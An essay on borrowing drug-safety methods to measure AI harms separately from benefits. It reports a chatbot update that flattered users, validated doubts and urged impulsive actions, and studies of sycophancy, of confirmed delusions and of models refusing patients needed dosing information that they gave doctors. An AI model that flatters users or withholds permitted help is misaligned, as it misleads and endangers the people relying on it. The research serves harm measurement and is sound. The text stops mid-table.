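# Measuring AI harms separately from AI benefits: methods from drug safety

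## Why medicine records harm apart from benefit, and the terms it uses

Pharmacovigilance is the detection, assessment and prevention of harms from medicines, mainly after they are on sale. It has its own forms, databases and statistics, separate from those of the clinical trials that establish whether a drug works. A company that wants to sell a new painkiller runs trials to show that the drug relieves pain. Once the drug is on sale, patients, doctors and the company report bleeding, rashes, deaths and other suspected harms, and safety reviewers look for patterns in those reports.

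AI developers also publish scores for how well their products do a job. Since about 2021, some researchers have argued that AI needs a separate record of harms as well, like the one medicine keeps.

### What a trial sized for benefit misses

Investigators design a trial around a benefit measure, which is any score of how well a product does its intended job, such as pain after six hours or blood pressure after twelve weeks. They calculate how many patients they need to tell a real improvement from chance, and recruit roughly that many. The number can be modest because a useful drug helps a good share of the people who take it.

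Harms may be far rarer than that. Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* that studies before approval generally enrol no more than 3,000 people. A reaction that affects one user in 10,000 will most likely not occur in a group that size. Trials also tend to leave out the very young, the very old, people with several diseases and people on other drugs, all of whom may take the product once it is on sale. Follow-up is short as well, and a trial that ends when the pain has gone cannot show damage that takes years to appear.

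Trials can also miss harms that nobody thought to look for. Investigators name the benefit in advance, but they can't list every possible harm, and an outcome that the trial's form doesn't ask for may go unrecorded. Some studies therefore include a harm endpoint, a defined harmful outcome that investigators commit in advance to count and report separately from benefit. Even large, experienced companies miss harms at this stage. Merck, for example, withdrew its painkiller rofecoxib in 2004, five years after approval, because of heart attacks and strokes.

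Monitoring a drug after it goes on sale fixes the problems of size, duration and selection, but it gives up random assignment. A trial assigns patients at random to the drug or to a comparison treatment, so researchers can be fairly confident that the drug caused a difference between the groups. Ordinary use has no such comparison group, which is the main reason the study of harms needed its own methods.

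### How the reporting schemes began

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in poisonous diethylene glycol, and the company had tested the mixture for flavour and appearance but not for toxicity. More than 100 people died, many of them children. Sulfanilamide itself worked. No American law required a safety test, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the stock only because it was labelled an "elixir", which meant it should have contained alcohol, and it did not. In 1938 Congress passed a law that made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The law did not set up a system for detecting harm after a drug went on sale.

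The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors came to prescribe it for morning sickness. It worked as a sedative, and adults seemed to tolerate it very well, but it harmed children whose mothers took it in early pregnancy. By the usual estimate, it harmed about 10,000 children, many of them born with missing or shortened limbs.

Two doctors warned about thalidomide by letter in late 1961. Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, wrote to Grünenthal in November urging it to withdraw the drug, and the company took it off the German market that month. In December *The Lancet* printed a few sentences from William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney. He had seen severe malformations in almost 20% of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide, against about 1.5% of babies in general, and asked whether other readers had seen the same. He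 named a suspected drug, described the harm and compared it with a background rate, which is most of what a safety reviewer would want today. He had to send his letter to a journal because no office existed to receive such reports.

The United States largely escaped the disaster because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, refused to approve the drug without better safety data. Congress still amended the law in 1962. Although the amendments were a response to harm, the best-known provision concerned benefit, requiring companies to prove in well-controlled studies that a drug worked. The amendments also required companies to report adverse effects to the FDA after a drug went on sale. Trials for benefit and reports for harm both took their modern American form in this law.

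Britain's Yellow Card scheme of 1964 gave doctors and dentists an office to report to, which McBride had lacked. They could post a card describing a reaction they suspected, without having to prove it. The scheme is the model for the spontaneous report, an unsolicited report of a suspected harm from a patient, professional, user or company. Such schemes depend on people choosing to report, and most reactions go unreported. In 1968 the World Health Organization started a programme in which ten countries pooled their reports, so that a harm too rare to stand out in any one country might show up in the combined data.

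### The terms, with one painkiller as the example

Suppose a man takes ibuprofen for a week for back pain and then goes into hospital with a bleeding stomach ulcer. The ulcer is an adverse event, which means any harmful occurrence after someone uses a product, whether or not the product caused it. If he had fallen off a ladder that week, the fall would also have been an adverse event. An adverse reaction is an adverse event that someone judges or suspects the product caused. The ulcer qualifies because stomach bleeding is a known effect of ibuprofen.

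Reporting schemes record harm separately from benefit so that they can collect reports before judging them. EMA's *Reporting suspected side effects* (2026), the European Medicines Agency's advice to the public, asks people to report even when they are unsure that the medicine was responsible, or when the leaflet already lists the effect. A single report therefore proves very little. The FDA warns users of its database that an event may have been caused by the disease under treatment, another drug or something else, and that nobody has verified what the reporter wrote.

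The hospital admission also makes the ulcer "serious", which in this field means that the event involves an outcome on a set list. The outcome codes in the FDA's *MDR Data Files*, which hold reports on medical devices, include death, threat to life, hospitalization, disability and congenital anomaly. "Severe" describes only intensity, so a blinding headache that passes in an hour is severe but not serious.

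A signal is information that suggests a new possible link between a product and a harm, and that is strong enough to justify investigation. If a dozen ibuprofen users reported over a few months that they had suddenly lost their sense of smell, and no leaflet mentioned this effect, the reports might amount to a signal, though they would not establish that ibuprofen was the cause. One more report of a bleeding ulcer would not be a signal, because ulcers are already a known harm of ibuprofen.

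How worried the reviewer should be depends on exposure, the amount of use during which the harm could have occurred. A dozen cases among 5,000 users are more worrying than a dozen among 50 million, but the reviewer cannot distinguish the two situations from the reports alone. In *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, the FDA rules out using device reports alone to calculate how often an event occurs, partly because many events go unreported and partly because the agency does not know how often people use each device.

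Most of this also applies to AI. For example, a parent might ask a chatbot how much ibuprofen to give a small child and follow the answer, and the child might end up in hospital.

| Drug safety | AI counterpart | In the chatbot case |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit measure | Capability benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for scoring what a model can do) or a user approval rating | Score on medical exam questions |
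| Harm endpoint | A harmful outcome that testers commit in advance to count separately | Overdose after dosing advice |
| Adverse event | AI incident (an event in which an AI system is implicated in harm) | The child's illness after the chat |
| Adverse reaction | Harm that someone judges or suspects the system to have caused | An overdose that a doctor traces to the answer |
| Serious | A listed outcome, as for drugs | Admission to hospital |
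| Signal | A possible new link between a system and a harm | Several reports of the same dosing error |
| Exposure | Users, conversations or completed tasks | Number of dosing questions answered |

The terms in the third row match least closely. Calling a system "implicated" implies a partial judgement about cause, which the drug term is designed to avoid, so a database that accepts only AI incidents may reject puzzling cases that a drug scheme would keep. Some definitions of an AI incident are also broader than the drug term because they include near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, such as a wrong dose that a pharmacist spots before the parent gives it. Totals therefore need careful interpretation. Balendran and colleagues cite a count of 10,196 AI incidents and hazards since 2014, but this figure combines actual and potential harm, and there is no measure of use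 to compare it with.

### The American system in late 2026

For decades the FDA kept a separate database for each family of products. On 11 March 2026 it launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which is meant to replace seven of them. The FDA said it received about 6 million reports a year and that the old databases cost about $37 million a year to run. It promised to publish reports in real time instead of quarterly.

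The first step covered drugs and biologics (medicines made from living sources), cosmetics, vaccines, and animal drugs and foods. For vaccines, "replace" overstates the change. In *The FDA’s New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database*, Michelle Fiscus, chief medical officer of the Association of Immunization Managers, explains that the older vaccine system, VAERS, kept its website, reporting infrastructure and reporting requirements, and that the new platform mainly changes how people view the data.

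Medical devices, human foods and tobacco products were due to follow by the end of May. Devices matter most here because they account for over two million reports a year, but their switch was delayed. The FDA's *eMDR System Enhancements* schedule moved it to 27 July, and in September still listed it as an upcoming change. The Capitol Forum's *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026), published on 18 August, drew on the old device database. In November the FDA still wrote that it "is implementing" AEMS. The merger was under way, but its completion for devices is unconfirmed, so anyone looking for device reports would be wise to search both the old database and AEMS. The status of foods and tobacco is also unclear.

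Merging databases makes reports easier to find but doesn't make them more accurate or complete. CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS*, from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, noted that it was unclear how the FDA would check reports it releases in real time. Fiscus expects more claims of vaccine injury from people who skip the disclaimers. A dashboard also can't restore what companies leave out. Kenner (2026), in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*, describes a study in *The BMJ* that found nearly 12,000 adverse events missing from the count because manufacturers had labelled reports of several events as reports of one.

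### The proposal to copy the practice for AI

In 2021 Embi proposed the word "algorithmovigilance" for pharmacovigilance applied to algorithms in health care. In 2024 Balendran and colleagues described what this might involve under five headings.

They began with evaluation after approval. Drug companies must produce periodic safety reports on products already on sale. The equivalent for a medical AI system would be repeated testing on data from later dates, other hospitals and other clinical settings. The tests would also cover the people who use the system or are affected by it. One of their examples, a study of software for detecting diabetic eye disease in Thai clinics, looked at how the system affected patients and how nurses used its predictions to make decisions.

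The second heading was case reporting. Anyone in contact with the system could file a report recording the software version, the hardware, the data processing and the events leading up to the error. The third heading was shared vocabulary. Drug reports already use MedDRA, an international dictionary of medical terms for regulators, so that two hospitals describe the same reaction in the same words. AI had nothing similar for describing models and their data.

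To judge whether a drug caused a harm, doctors can stop the drug to see whether the harm ends (dechallenge) and restart it to see whether the harm returns (rechallenge). Balendran and colleagues suggested that engineers reproduce an AI system's error and then run ablation studies, which test the parts of the system to find the one responsible. Their last step was to tell people about the harms. They proposed that each medical AI system carry a table like those in European drug summaries, which sort side effects into frequency bands, from very common (at least one user in 10) to very rare (fewer than one in 10,000).

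The five headings are still a good starting list, but they suit a hospital model that stays the same between approvals better than a product that changes every few weeks. A report on such a product may describe a version that has already been replaced. Balendran and colleagues recognized part of this problem, noting that developers can update an AI system far more easily than a company can change a drug, and that the system's performance depends on the surrounding software and workflow as well as on the patient.

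The frequency table is a harder problem because it needs a count of use, which none of the five headings provides. The headings also don't specify what testers should commit to counting before release, or who would have the power to withdraw a system.

Anyone building the whole arrangement for AI has more to do, roughly in this order:

1. Check whether the existing benefit scores already reveal the harm.
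2. Fix harm endpoints before testing starts.
3. Design a report form, and get people to use it.
4. Decide which events the law should oblige companies to report.
5. Compare proportions of reports to find signals.
6. Measure exposure, so that counts become rates.
7. Judge whether the product caused the harm.
8. Settle who reviews the evidence and who can act on it.
9. Match the methods to the kinds of harm that AI can do, and identify the harms that none of them will detect.

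## Checking whether benefit scores already reveal the harm

A separate record of harms takes staff, rules and money. If a developer could already detect a harm from benchmark scores or user ratings, it could track those instead and save the expense.

A benefit measure may fail to reveal a harm because the two are unrelated, as blood pressure readings are to liver damage. The harm may also improve the benefit score. Patients might give an addictive painkiller excellent ratings, and a company that chose its products by rating would then choose the more addictive one. The evidence on AI includes cases of both, as well as some harms that shrink as models become more capable.

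### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the new version was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too much. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the tests the company ran before the release.

OpenAI first ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. It also ran safety evaluations that could block a launch. These mostly concerned malicious users, although some covered sensitive subjects such as suicide and health. Experienced model designers then talked to the new version. Finally, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers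 and how they used the product.

OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test that counted sycophantic answers, even though staff had been discussing the risk for some time. It therefore had to weigh good test results against a few people's unease, and it decided to release the new version based on the results.

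Early on, OpenAI attributed the change to a combination of adjustments to training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

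The A/B test then scored the new version partly on the same kind of rating. If people tend to click thumbs-up when a chatbot flatters them, training on those clicks will produce more flattery, and the flattery will raise the score in a test based on clicks. A larger A/B test would not have helped, because it would only have measured more precisely how much people liked being flattered.

The release reached all users by Friday 25 April. Over the weekend, people posted screenshots of ChatGPT praising bad ideas, while OpenAI monitored usage and feedback. In response, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Restoring an old version helps to establish what caused a problem, much as stopping a drug does. OpenAI acknowledged that the new version had not only flattered users but also validated doubts,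 fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI did not publish the size of the A/B result or any count of people harmed, so we can't tell from this episode how much damage a sycophantic model does. But the episode shows that a product can pass a fairly thorough set of benefit tests and a safety review, and its maker can still withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's remedy was to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good.

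### Conversations that users rated highly

One bad update could be an accident of one training run. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar pattern in ordinary use by analysing 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They used software to classify and summarise the chats so that researchers did not have to read them.

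The researchers studied a harm they called "disempowerment". They defined a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments do not reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values. A transcript seldom shows what a person values or does next, so the researchers rated disempowerment *potential* instead. In drug safety terms, they were mostly recording hazards rather than adverse events.

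A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations of little relevance, such as purely technical work. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe in each of three categories. More than 95% of these ratings were within one level of human ratings. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because it counts "moderate" as a match for "mild". Haiku also removed about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.

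The table gives the rates for severe cases, taken from Anthropic's summary of the study. The last two columns come from a separate set of conversations that users had rated.

| Type of potential | Example of a severe case | Severe cases | Thumbs-up rate when moderate or severe | Thumbs-up rate when the harm seemed to have occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 conversations | Above average | Above average |
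| Value judgment distortion | The user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

These rates are small, but chatbots are very widely used. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential for reality distortion. The risk was also concentrated in certain subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one type, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Software conversations made up about 40% of use, so an average over all conversations would mostly reflect them.

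The ratings came from 563,612 conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 in which users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Overall, 79.8% were positive. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received positive ratings more often than that in all three categories. The researchers found the same pattern across subject areas, so the result is not simply due to people rating personal advice more kindly than help with code.

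Ratings fell below average when there were signs that the user had adopted the AI's value judgments or acted on its advice against their own values. Part of that fall comes from the method, because the software counted expressions of regret among those signs. More worryingly, users who seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in some cases acted on it, still gave above-average ratings. They did not think anything had gone wrong, so they had no reason to complain and are unlikely to send in a report.

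The trend over time supports the same conclusion. The share of positive ratings rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, and the share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential also rose, especially after May 2025. The researchers can't say why, and the kind of person who leaves ratings may have changed. But a manager who followed only the ratings would have seen improvement and missed the rise in disempowerment potential.

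This study has important weaknesses as evidence about ratings. Users choose whether to rate, they rate a whole conversation rather than one answer, and nobody knows what they would have thought of a less agreeable reply.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) supplied the missing comparison in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* by randomly assigning people to a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI. In one experiment, 804 people read about a quarrel in which most human judges had thought the narrator was in the wrong. They then read an AI answer that either sided with the narrator or agreed with the judges, and responded as if they were the narrator. In another, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with one of two chatbots over eight rounds.

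| Result of the sycophantic version, compared with the other | Written quarrel | Live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rated quality of the answers | 9% higher | 9% higher |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic version more and were more willing to use it again. The benefit and harm measures, taken from the same people after the same conversation, moved in opposite directions. The version that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026 covers three experiments with 2,405 participants in total and reaches the same conclusion.

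The outcome was what people said they would do immediately afterwards, not whether they later apologized to anyone. The effect on willingness to repair was also much smaller in the live chat experiment, which is closer to real life, at about half a point on a seven-point scale. But I don't expect these limits to reverse the finding about ratings, which was equally strong in both settings.

Developers also use preference models, which are automated stand-ins for user ratings, to score answers during training. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies and used the model to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each. The selected answers were disempowering about as often as answers chosen without it. The prompts were artificial and the grading was noisy, but on this test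 the model's scores, a fairly broad measure of quality, had almost no connection with the harm.

### Harm rates among capable models

Medical advice allows a more direct check, because doctors can say which actions would hurt a patient. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a test from 100 real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. They added ten variants of each question, changing details that should not affect the advice, for a total of 1,100 tasks.

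Three doctors independently rated each of 4,249 possible actions on a scale from 1 to 9. A 9 meant that omitting the action could cause severe harm, and a 1 meant that taking it could. An error counted as severe only if all three doctors agreed. An AI grader then compared each model's advice with the list. Its judgments matched doctors' judgments about as closely as doctors' judgments matched one another.

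In the revised version of the study, the share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% for the best system to 24.6% for the worst. Over 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a critical test. Doing nothing had potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, so every system tested was safer than no advice. This comparison slightly favors the systems because the patients' doctors already thought a specialist's opinion was needed. The percentages describe what could happen if a doctor followed the advice as a complete plan, not how often patients were injured.

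An earlier version of the study compared 31 models' safety scores with their results on other benchmarks. Safety had a correlation of 0.61 with GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and 0.64 with LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in safety scores that each benchmark accounts for, 37% and 41%. The correlation between safety and MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, was not statistically significant, so a hospital that chose a model by its MedQA score would have learned little about how safe the model's advice was.

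These figures come from a modest number of models, most of them now obsolete, and the revised version does not repeat the analysis. Whether user approval is a good sign seems to depend on the harm. Votes on LMArena were associated with safer medical advice, but thumbs-up ratings in the Claude study were associated with disempowerment potential.

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomized trial with 101 doctors in general fields such as internal and family medicine. Each doctor wrote plans for six cases, two with conventional references, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI significantly improved the plans, but many doctors barely used it, and those who did use it left out many of its appropriate suggestions. If they had added every suggestion to their own plans, those plans would have scored higher than both the ones they actually wrote and GPT-5.4's.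 A model's harm rate when tested alone is therefore a poor guide to the harm rate of a clinic that uses it.

The trial's main score makes it hard to measure harm separately because it combines precision (roughly, the share of a plan's recommendations that were appropriate) with recall (the share of appropriate actions that the plan included), giving more weight to more serious actions. The formula is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). A plan with precision of 0.9 and recall of 0.6 scores 0.72, and so does a plan with precision of 0.6 and recall of 0.9. The first plan leaves out much of what the patient needs, while the second recommends much more that the patient should not have. A safety reviewer would want to see these two failures separately, along with the share of cases with severe errors.

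### When a capability score is enough

The main argument against measuring harms separately is that better models make fewer mistakes of most kinds. If so, a harm score may add no information beyond the capability score. Ren, Basart and colleagues tested this idea in *Safetywashing* (2024). They combined many capability benchmarks into one general score for each of several dozen models and checked how strongly scores on various safety benchmarks correlated with it.

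Scores on many safety benchmarks closely followed general capability, including scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Other measures did not improve with capability. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, for instance, more capable models were more dangerous. The researchers worried that companies could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety, which they called safetywashing. They recommended that safety researchers concentrate on measures that do not simply rise with capability.

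The models in that study are long out of date, but anyone deciding whether to build a new harm measure can still use its method as an easy first check. They can run a trial version on a range of models and calculate its correlation with existing benefit scores. If the correlation is very high, the new measure may not help much in choosing between models. By this standard, the NOHARM safety score, with correlations of about 0.6, would be worth having.

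Some recent evidence also supports the optimistic view. Anthropic says sycophantic behaviour has been declining across generations of its models, and every system in the revised NOHARM study did better than doing nothing.

Even a high correlation across models wouldn't show whether the next version of one model is worse than the last, which is what a developer usually needs to know. Sycophancy might fall from one generation to the next and still jump in a single update, as it did in April 2025. The correlation also wouldn't show how often any model causes harm. The best model on a science exam might have potential for severe harm in 3% of medical cases or in 0.03%, and a hospital would need to know which.

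### Why omissions have to count

Suppose a chatbot refuses every question about children's ibuprofen doses. It will never state a wrong dose, so a record of harmful answers will make it look perfectly safe, even though some of the parents it turns away will guess the dose.

NOHARM includes an extreme case of this problem. Doing nothing would rank first if only harmful acts counted, because it involves no harmful recommendations, but it ranks last when harmful omissions count too.

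*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) studied the problem in 60 medical scenarios designed to set caution against the patient's needs. Each answer was scored separately for omission (0 to 4) and for commission, meaning harm from what the answer did say (0 to 3). In one scenario, a person who has taken a high dose of alprazolam for three years has ten days of pills left and cannot see a psychiatrist for six weeks. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures. Claude Opus 4.6 warned of the danger and suggested ways to get a prescription, but it refused to give a schedule for reducing the dose in all five graded answers. When a psychiatrist asked about such a patient, it gave a schedule all five times.

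The benchmark includes 22 such pairs. With GPT-5.2 excluded for technical reasons, the other five models omitted more in the patient's version, by an average of 0.38 points. In the eight pairs that Gringras examined in detail, models answering a patient covered 68.9% of the actions likely to trigger their caution, compared with 82.0% when answering a doctor. For other necessary actions, the figures were almost equal, at 71.2% and 72.9%. A model that gives a doctor the information must have it, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the difference.

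Measuring only harmful acts can make a technical fault look like good behaviour. GPT-5.2 had the lowest commission score of the six models, at 0.09, and the second-highest omission score, at 1.13. But 18 of its 125 answers were empty, and without them its omission score fell to 0.64. An empty answer contains no dangerous advice, so it adds nothing to the commission score.

The case against safety training is weaker than these examples suggest. Gringras predicted that models with more safety training would withhold more from patients but did not find this, though five models are too few to be conclusive. The paired questions also differed in wording beyond the asker's profession, and Claude Opus 4.6 was both the main grader and one of the models tested. With a separate grader, Gemini 3 Flash, the average gap was smaller, at 0.22 points. Most of that gap was due to Llama 4, and Opus showed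 almost none.

Omissions are also hard to grade consistently. Opus scored 551 answers as causing some harm by omission, and Gemini scored 477 of those as causing none. Two doctors who used Gemini's scoring rules agreed with it about as well as they agreed with each other, so the rules probably account for much of the difference. Those rules were lenient towards refusals that sent the person to help they could use, which some doctors would consider good practice. Anyone who counts omissions therefore has to decide in advance which actions a good answer must include. The test also needs cases in which caution is correct, or it will reward models for answering everything. IatroBench has six such cases, including a request for an insulin dose without the information needed to calculate it.

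### Which harms need their own measure

Harms that users enjoy have the strongest case for being measured separately from benefits. Flattery, false reassurance and confirming delusions can all raise approval ratings, so a developer needs to count them regardless of user satisfaction. A high count also needs to be enough to stop a release, since OpenAI overrode a warning from its testers because the ratings were good.

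Severe errors in high-stakes advice also need a separate measure. They become rarer as models improve, but general capability scores explain less than half of the variation in these errors and don't show how often they occur. By contrast, a developer could reasonably use capability scores to compare models on simple factual mistakes, after checking that models with higher scores make fewer of them.

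A count of any type of harm should include failures to act when a person depends on the system for something they need. Otherwise the easiest way to improve a safety score is to refuse more often, and no one will count the resulting injuries. Drug regulators have a limited version of this rule. In Europe, companies must report when a vaccine or a contraceptive fails to work, even if it did nothing else to the patient. For AI, the natural comparison is with what the person would have done without the system, which might be seeing a doctor, searching the web or going without help.

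## Fixing harm endpoints before testing starts

In April 2025, OpenAI's testers were uneasy about a model, but the company had no count of the model's flattering answers to compare with their concerns. Drug trial investigators try to avoid this problem by writing a protocol before the first patient enrols. The protocol specifies which harms they will count, how they will look for them and which results would end the trial early.

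### How a drug trial plans for harm

Suppose investigators suspect that a new drug disturbs sleep. They can give every patient the same insomnia questionnaire at fixed times, or wait for patients to mention sleeping badly. Junqueira, Zorzela and colleagues (2023), in *CONSORT Harms 2022 statement, explanation, and elaboration*, call the first approach systematic and the second non-systematic. Investigators who question everyone will usually record more insomnia, so two trials of the same drug can report quite different rates. The complaints that patients volunteer are still worth collecting because they can reveal harms the questionnaire doesn't cover, such as a rash.

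Investigators must also choose a definition and a time window for each harm they plan to measure. Heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, sometimes causes a dangerous clotting disorder 5 to 14 days after treatment begins. In one trial, doctors checked for the disorder only on days 1 to 5 after surgery. Reviewers who later studied the disorder excluded that trial because the checks ended too early to detect it.

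The protocol must also specify whom to count. To measure benefit, investigators usually compare everyone they randomly assigned, including people who never took the drug, because leaving out dropouts could make the drug look better than it is. To measure harm, they often count only people who received at least one dose, known as the safety population, because including people who never took the drug would lower the measured harm rate.

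Doctors then grade how severe each event was. Cancer trials commonly use a scale from 1 (mild) to 5 (fatal), and Wu and colleagues used the World Health Organization's definitions of harm severity when they built NOHARM. If investigators publish only the events at grade 3 or above, they leave out milder harms that can still make someone give up a treatment. Listing only the harms that affected at least 5% of patients can also leave out rare, fatal ones. Junqueira and colleagues advise against both kinds of cut-off.

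In most large drug trials, patients and their doctors don't know who is taking the drug and who is taking a placebo. This blinding keeps expectations from affecting the results, but it also prevents the doctors from seeing that one group is faring worse. Sponsors therefore appoint an independent data monitoring committee, whose members can see each group's results during the trial and recommend stopping it. According to *Rationale, design, and baseline characteristics of a randomized, placebo-controlled cardiovascular outcome trial*, the committee for a large trial of the diabetes drug empagliflozin reviewed safety data every 90 days, and more often on request.

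With a stopping rule, such a committee knows in advance how much harm is too much. *Rationale and design of a cardiac safety study for reduced cardiotoxicity surveillance* describes a very simple rule, for a study of whether breast cancer patients on trastuzumab, which can damage the heart, could manage with fewer heart checks. The investigators planned to enrol 190 patients and expected about two to have a cardiac event within a year. If four did, the study would stop. Even if the expected rate is exactly right, chance alone would stop the study between 15% and 20% of the time.

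### What published trials leave out

CONSORT is a checklist that medical journals use for reports of randomized trials. Junqueira and colleagues modified 13 of its items, mostly by adding harms wherever the checklist dealt with outcomes in general, and wrote three new ones. The new items ask authors to do the following:

- describe how they identified any outcomes they had not planned to measure
- explain why they left an outcome out of the report, and where readers can find the data
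- report zero events if they observed no harms

Without that zero, a reader can't tell whether a harm never happened or nobody checked for it. Junqueira and colleagues also want authors to stop calling treatments "safe", since readers may think the word means a treatment does no harm.

Most trials fall well short of this standard. An overview by the same group covered 522 trials, which earlier reviewers had compared with the 2004 version of the harms checklist. Depending on the checklist item, 9% to 69% of trials reported it, and trials published after 2004 did only slightly better than earlier ones. In trials of psychiatric drugs, more than half of the deaths and suicides never appeared in the published reports.

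Reviews of narrower fields have found similar gaps. *Assessment of Harms Reporting Quality in Randomized Controlled Trials of Aesthetic Rhinoplasty* found that only 14 of 58 trials of cosmetic nose surgery adequately defined their benefit and harm outcomes in advance. None of the eight trials in *Side-effects of mdma-assisted psychotherapy* followed more than 70% of the 2022 recommendations, the reviewers' threshold for adequate reporting. This comparison is a little unfair because most of the eight were published before the 2022 checklist, but the 2004 version already covered much of the same information.

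The *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) has since updated the main checklist. But better reporting can't recover data that nobody collected, so the protocol has to come first. Writing it first also limits wishful thinking, because an AI developer that chooses its harm measures after seeing the results can choose the ones on which its model did well.

### What zero failures can prove

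Suppose a developer runs 3,000 test prompts and finds no dangerous answers. The model's true failure rate could still be well above zero.

If the true rate is p, each prompt has a chance of 1 − p of passing, and n independent prompts have a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ of all passing. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a perfect result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

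For 3,000 clean prompts, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day could still produce 100,000 failures a day. To lower the bound to 1 in a million, the developer would need 3 million clean prompts.

A test of this size can easily miss a real problem. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for action distortion in 1 in 6,000 conversations with Claude. At that rate, a random sample of 3,000 conversations would contain no case about 61% of the time. The rate for severe reality distortion was 1 in 1,300, so the sample would contain no case about 10% of the time.

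One failure raises the upper bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. After fixing a failure, a developer needs fresh prompts to get back to 3/n. Rerunning the same prompts isn't enough, because the fix may work only on the prompt that revealed the problem.

The rule assumes that the test prompts resemble real use. If every test prompt is a single short question, a clean result gives no upper bound for conversations that go on for hours. The rule also assumes that the prompts are independent. NOHARM's 1,100 tasks are variations on only 100 questions, so they may count as little more than 100 independent prompts. Finally, the grader has to catch every failure. If it catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n.

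Developers can learn more from the same number of prompts by testing where they expect trouble. Suppose 1% of conversations are about doses of medicine, and 3,000 realistic prompts of that kind produce no failures. The bound within this category is again 1 in 1,000, but the category has only a million conversations a day, so it could account for at most about 1,000 failures a day. The developer would still learn nothing from this test about the other 99% of conversations.

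### Rosiglitazone and the 2008 rule for diabetes drugs

Many harms also occur without the product, so zero cases is not a realistic goal for them. Some people with type 2 diabetes have heart attacks whether or not they take a new drug, so investigators have to show that the drug doesn't cause too many more.

Before 2008 the FDA approved diabetes drugs mainly because they lowered HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar. According to *More Than 7 Years of Hindsight* (Regier, Venkat and Close, 2016), the trials behind those approvals typically lasted six months, enrolled people who had not had diabetes for long and often excluded anyone with heart disease. If a patient had a heart attack, the local investigator reported it, and no central panel checked the diagnosis.

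Rosiglitazone, sold as Avandia, lowered blood sugar, but in 2007 the cardiologist Steven Nissen and a colleague combined 42 trials of the drug and estimated that it raised the risk of a heart attack by 43% and the risk of cardiovascular death by 64% (FDA, 2018). The second increase was not statistically significant, and most of the trials were fairly small. Congress opened an investigation, and critics accused the FDA of failing to protect the public. The FDA exonerated the drug years later, but a large trial with a harm endpoint could have answered the question sooner.

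In July 2008 the FDA's advisers voted 14 to 2 in favour of requiring long-term cardiovascular evidence for every new drug that lowers blood sugar. That December, in *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), the FDA asked companies to estimate a risk ratio, the rate of cardiovascular events on the new drug divided by the rate in the comparison group. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval, roughly the highest ratio that still fitted the data, determined what a company had to do next.

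| Upper end of the interval | Consequence |
|---|---|
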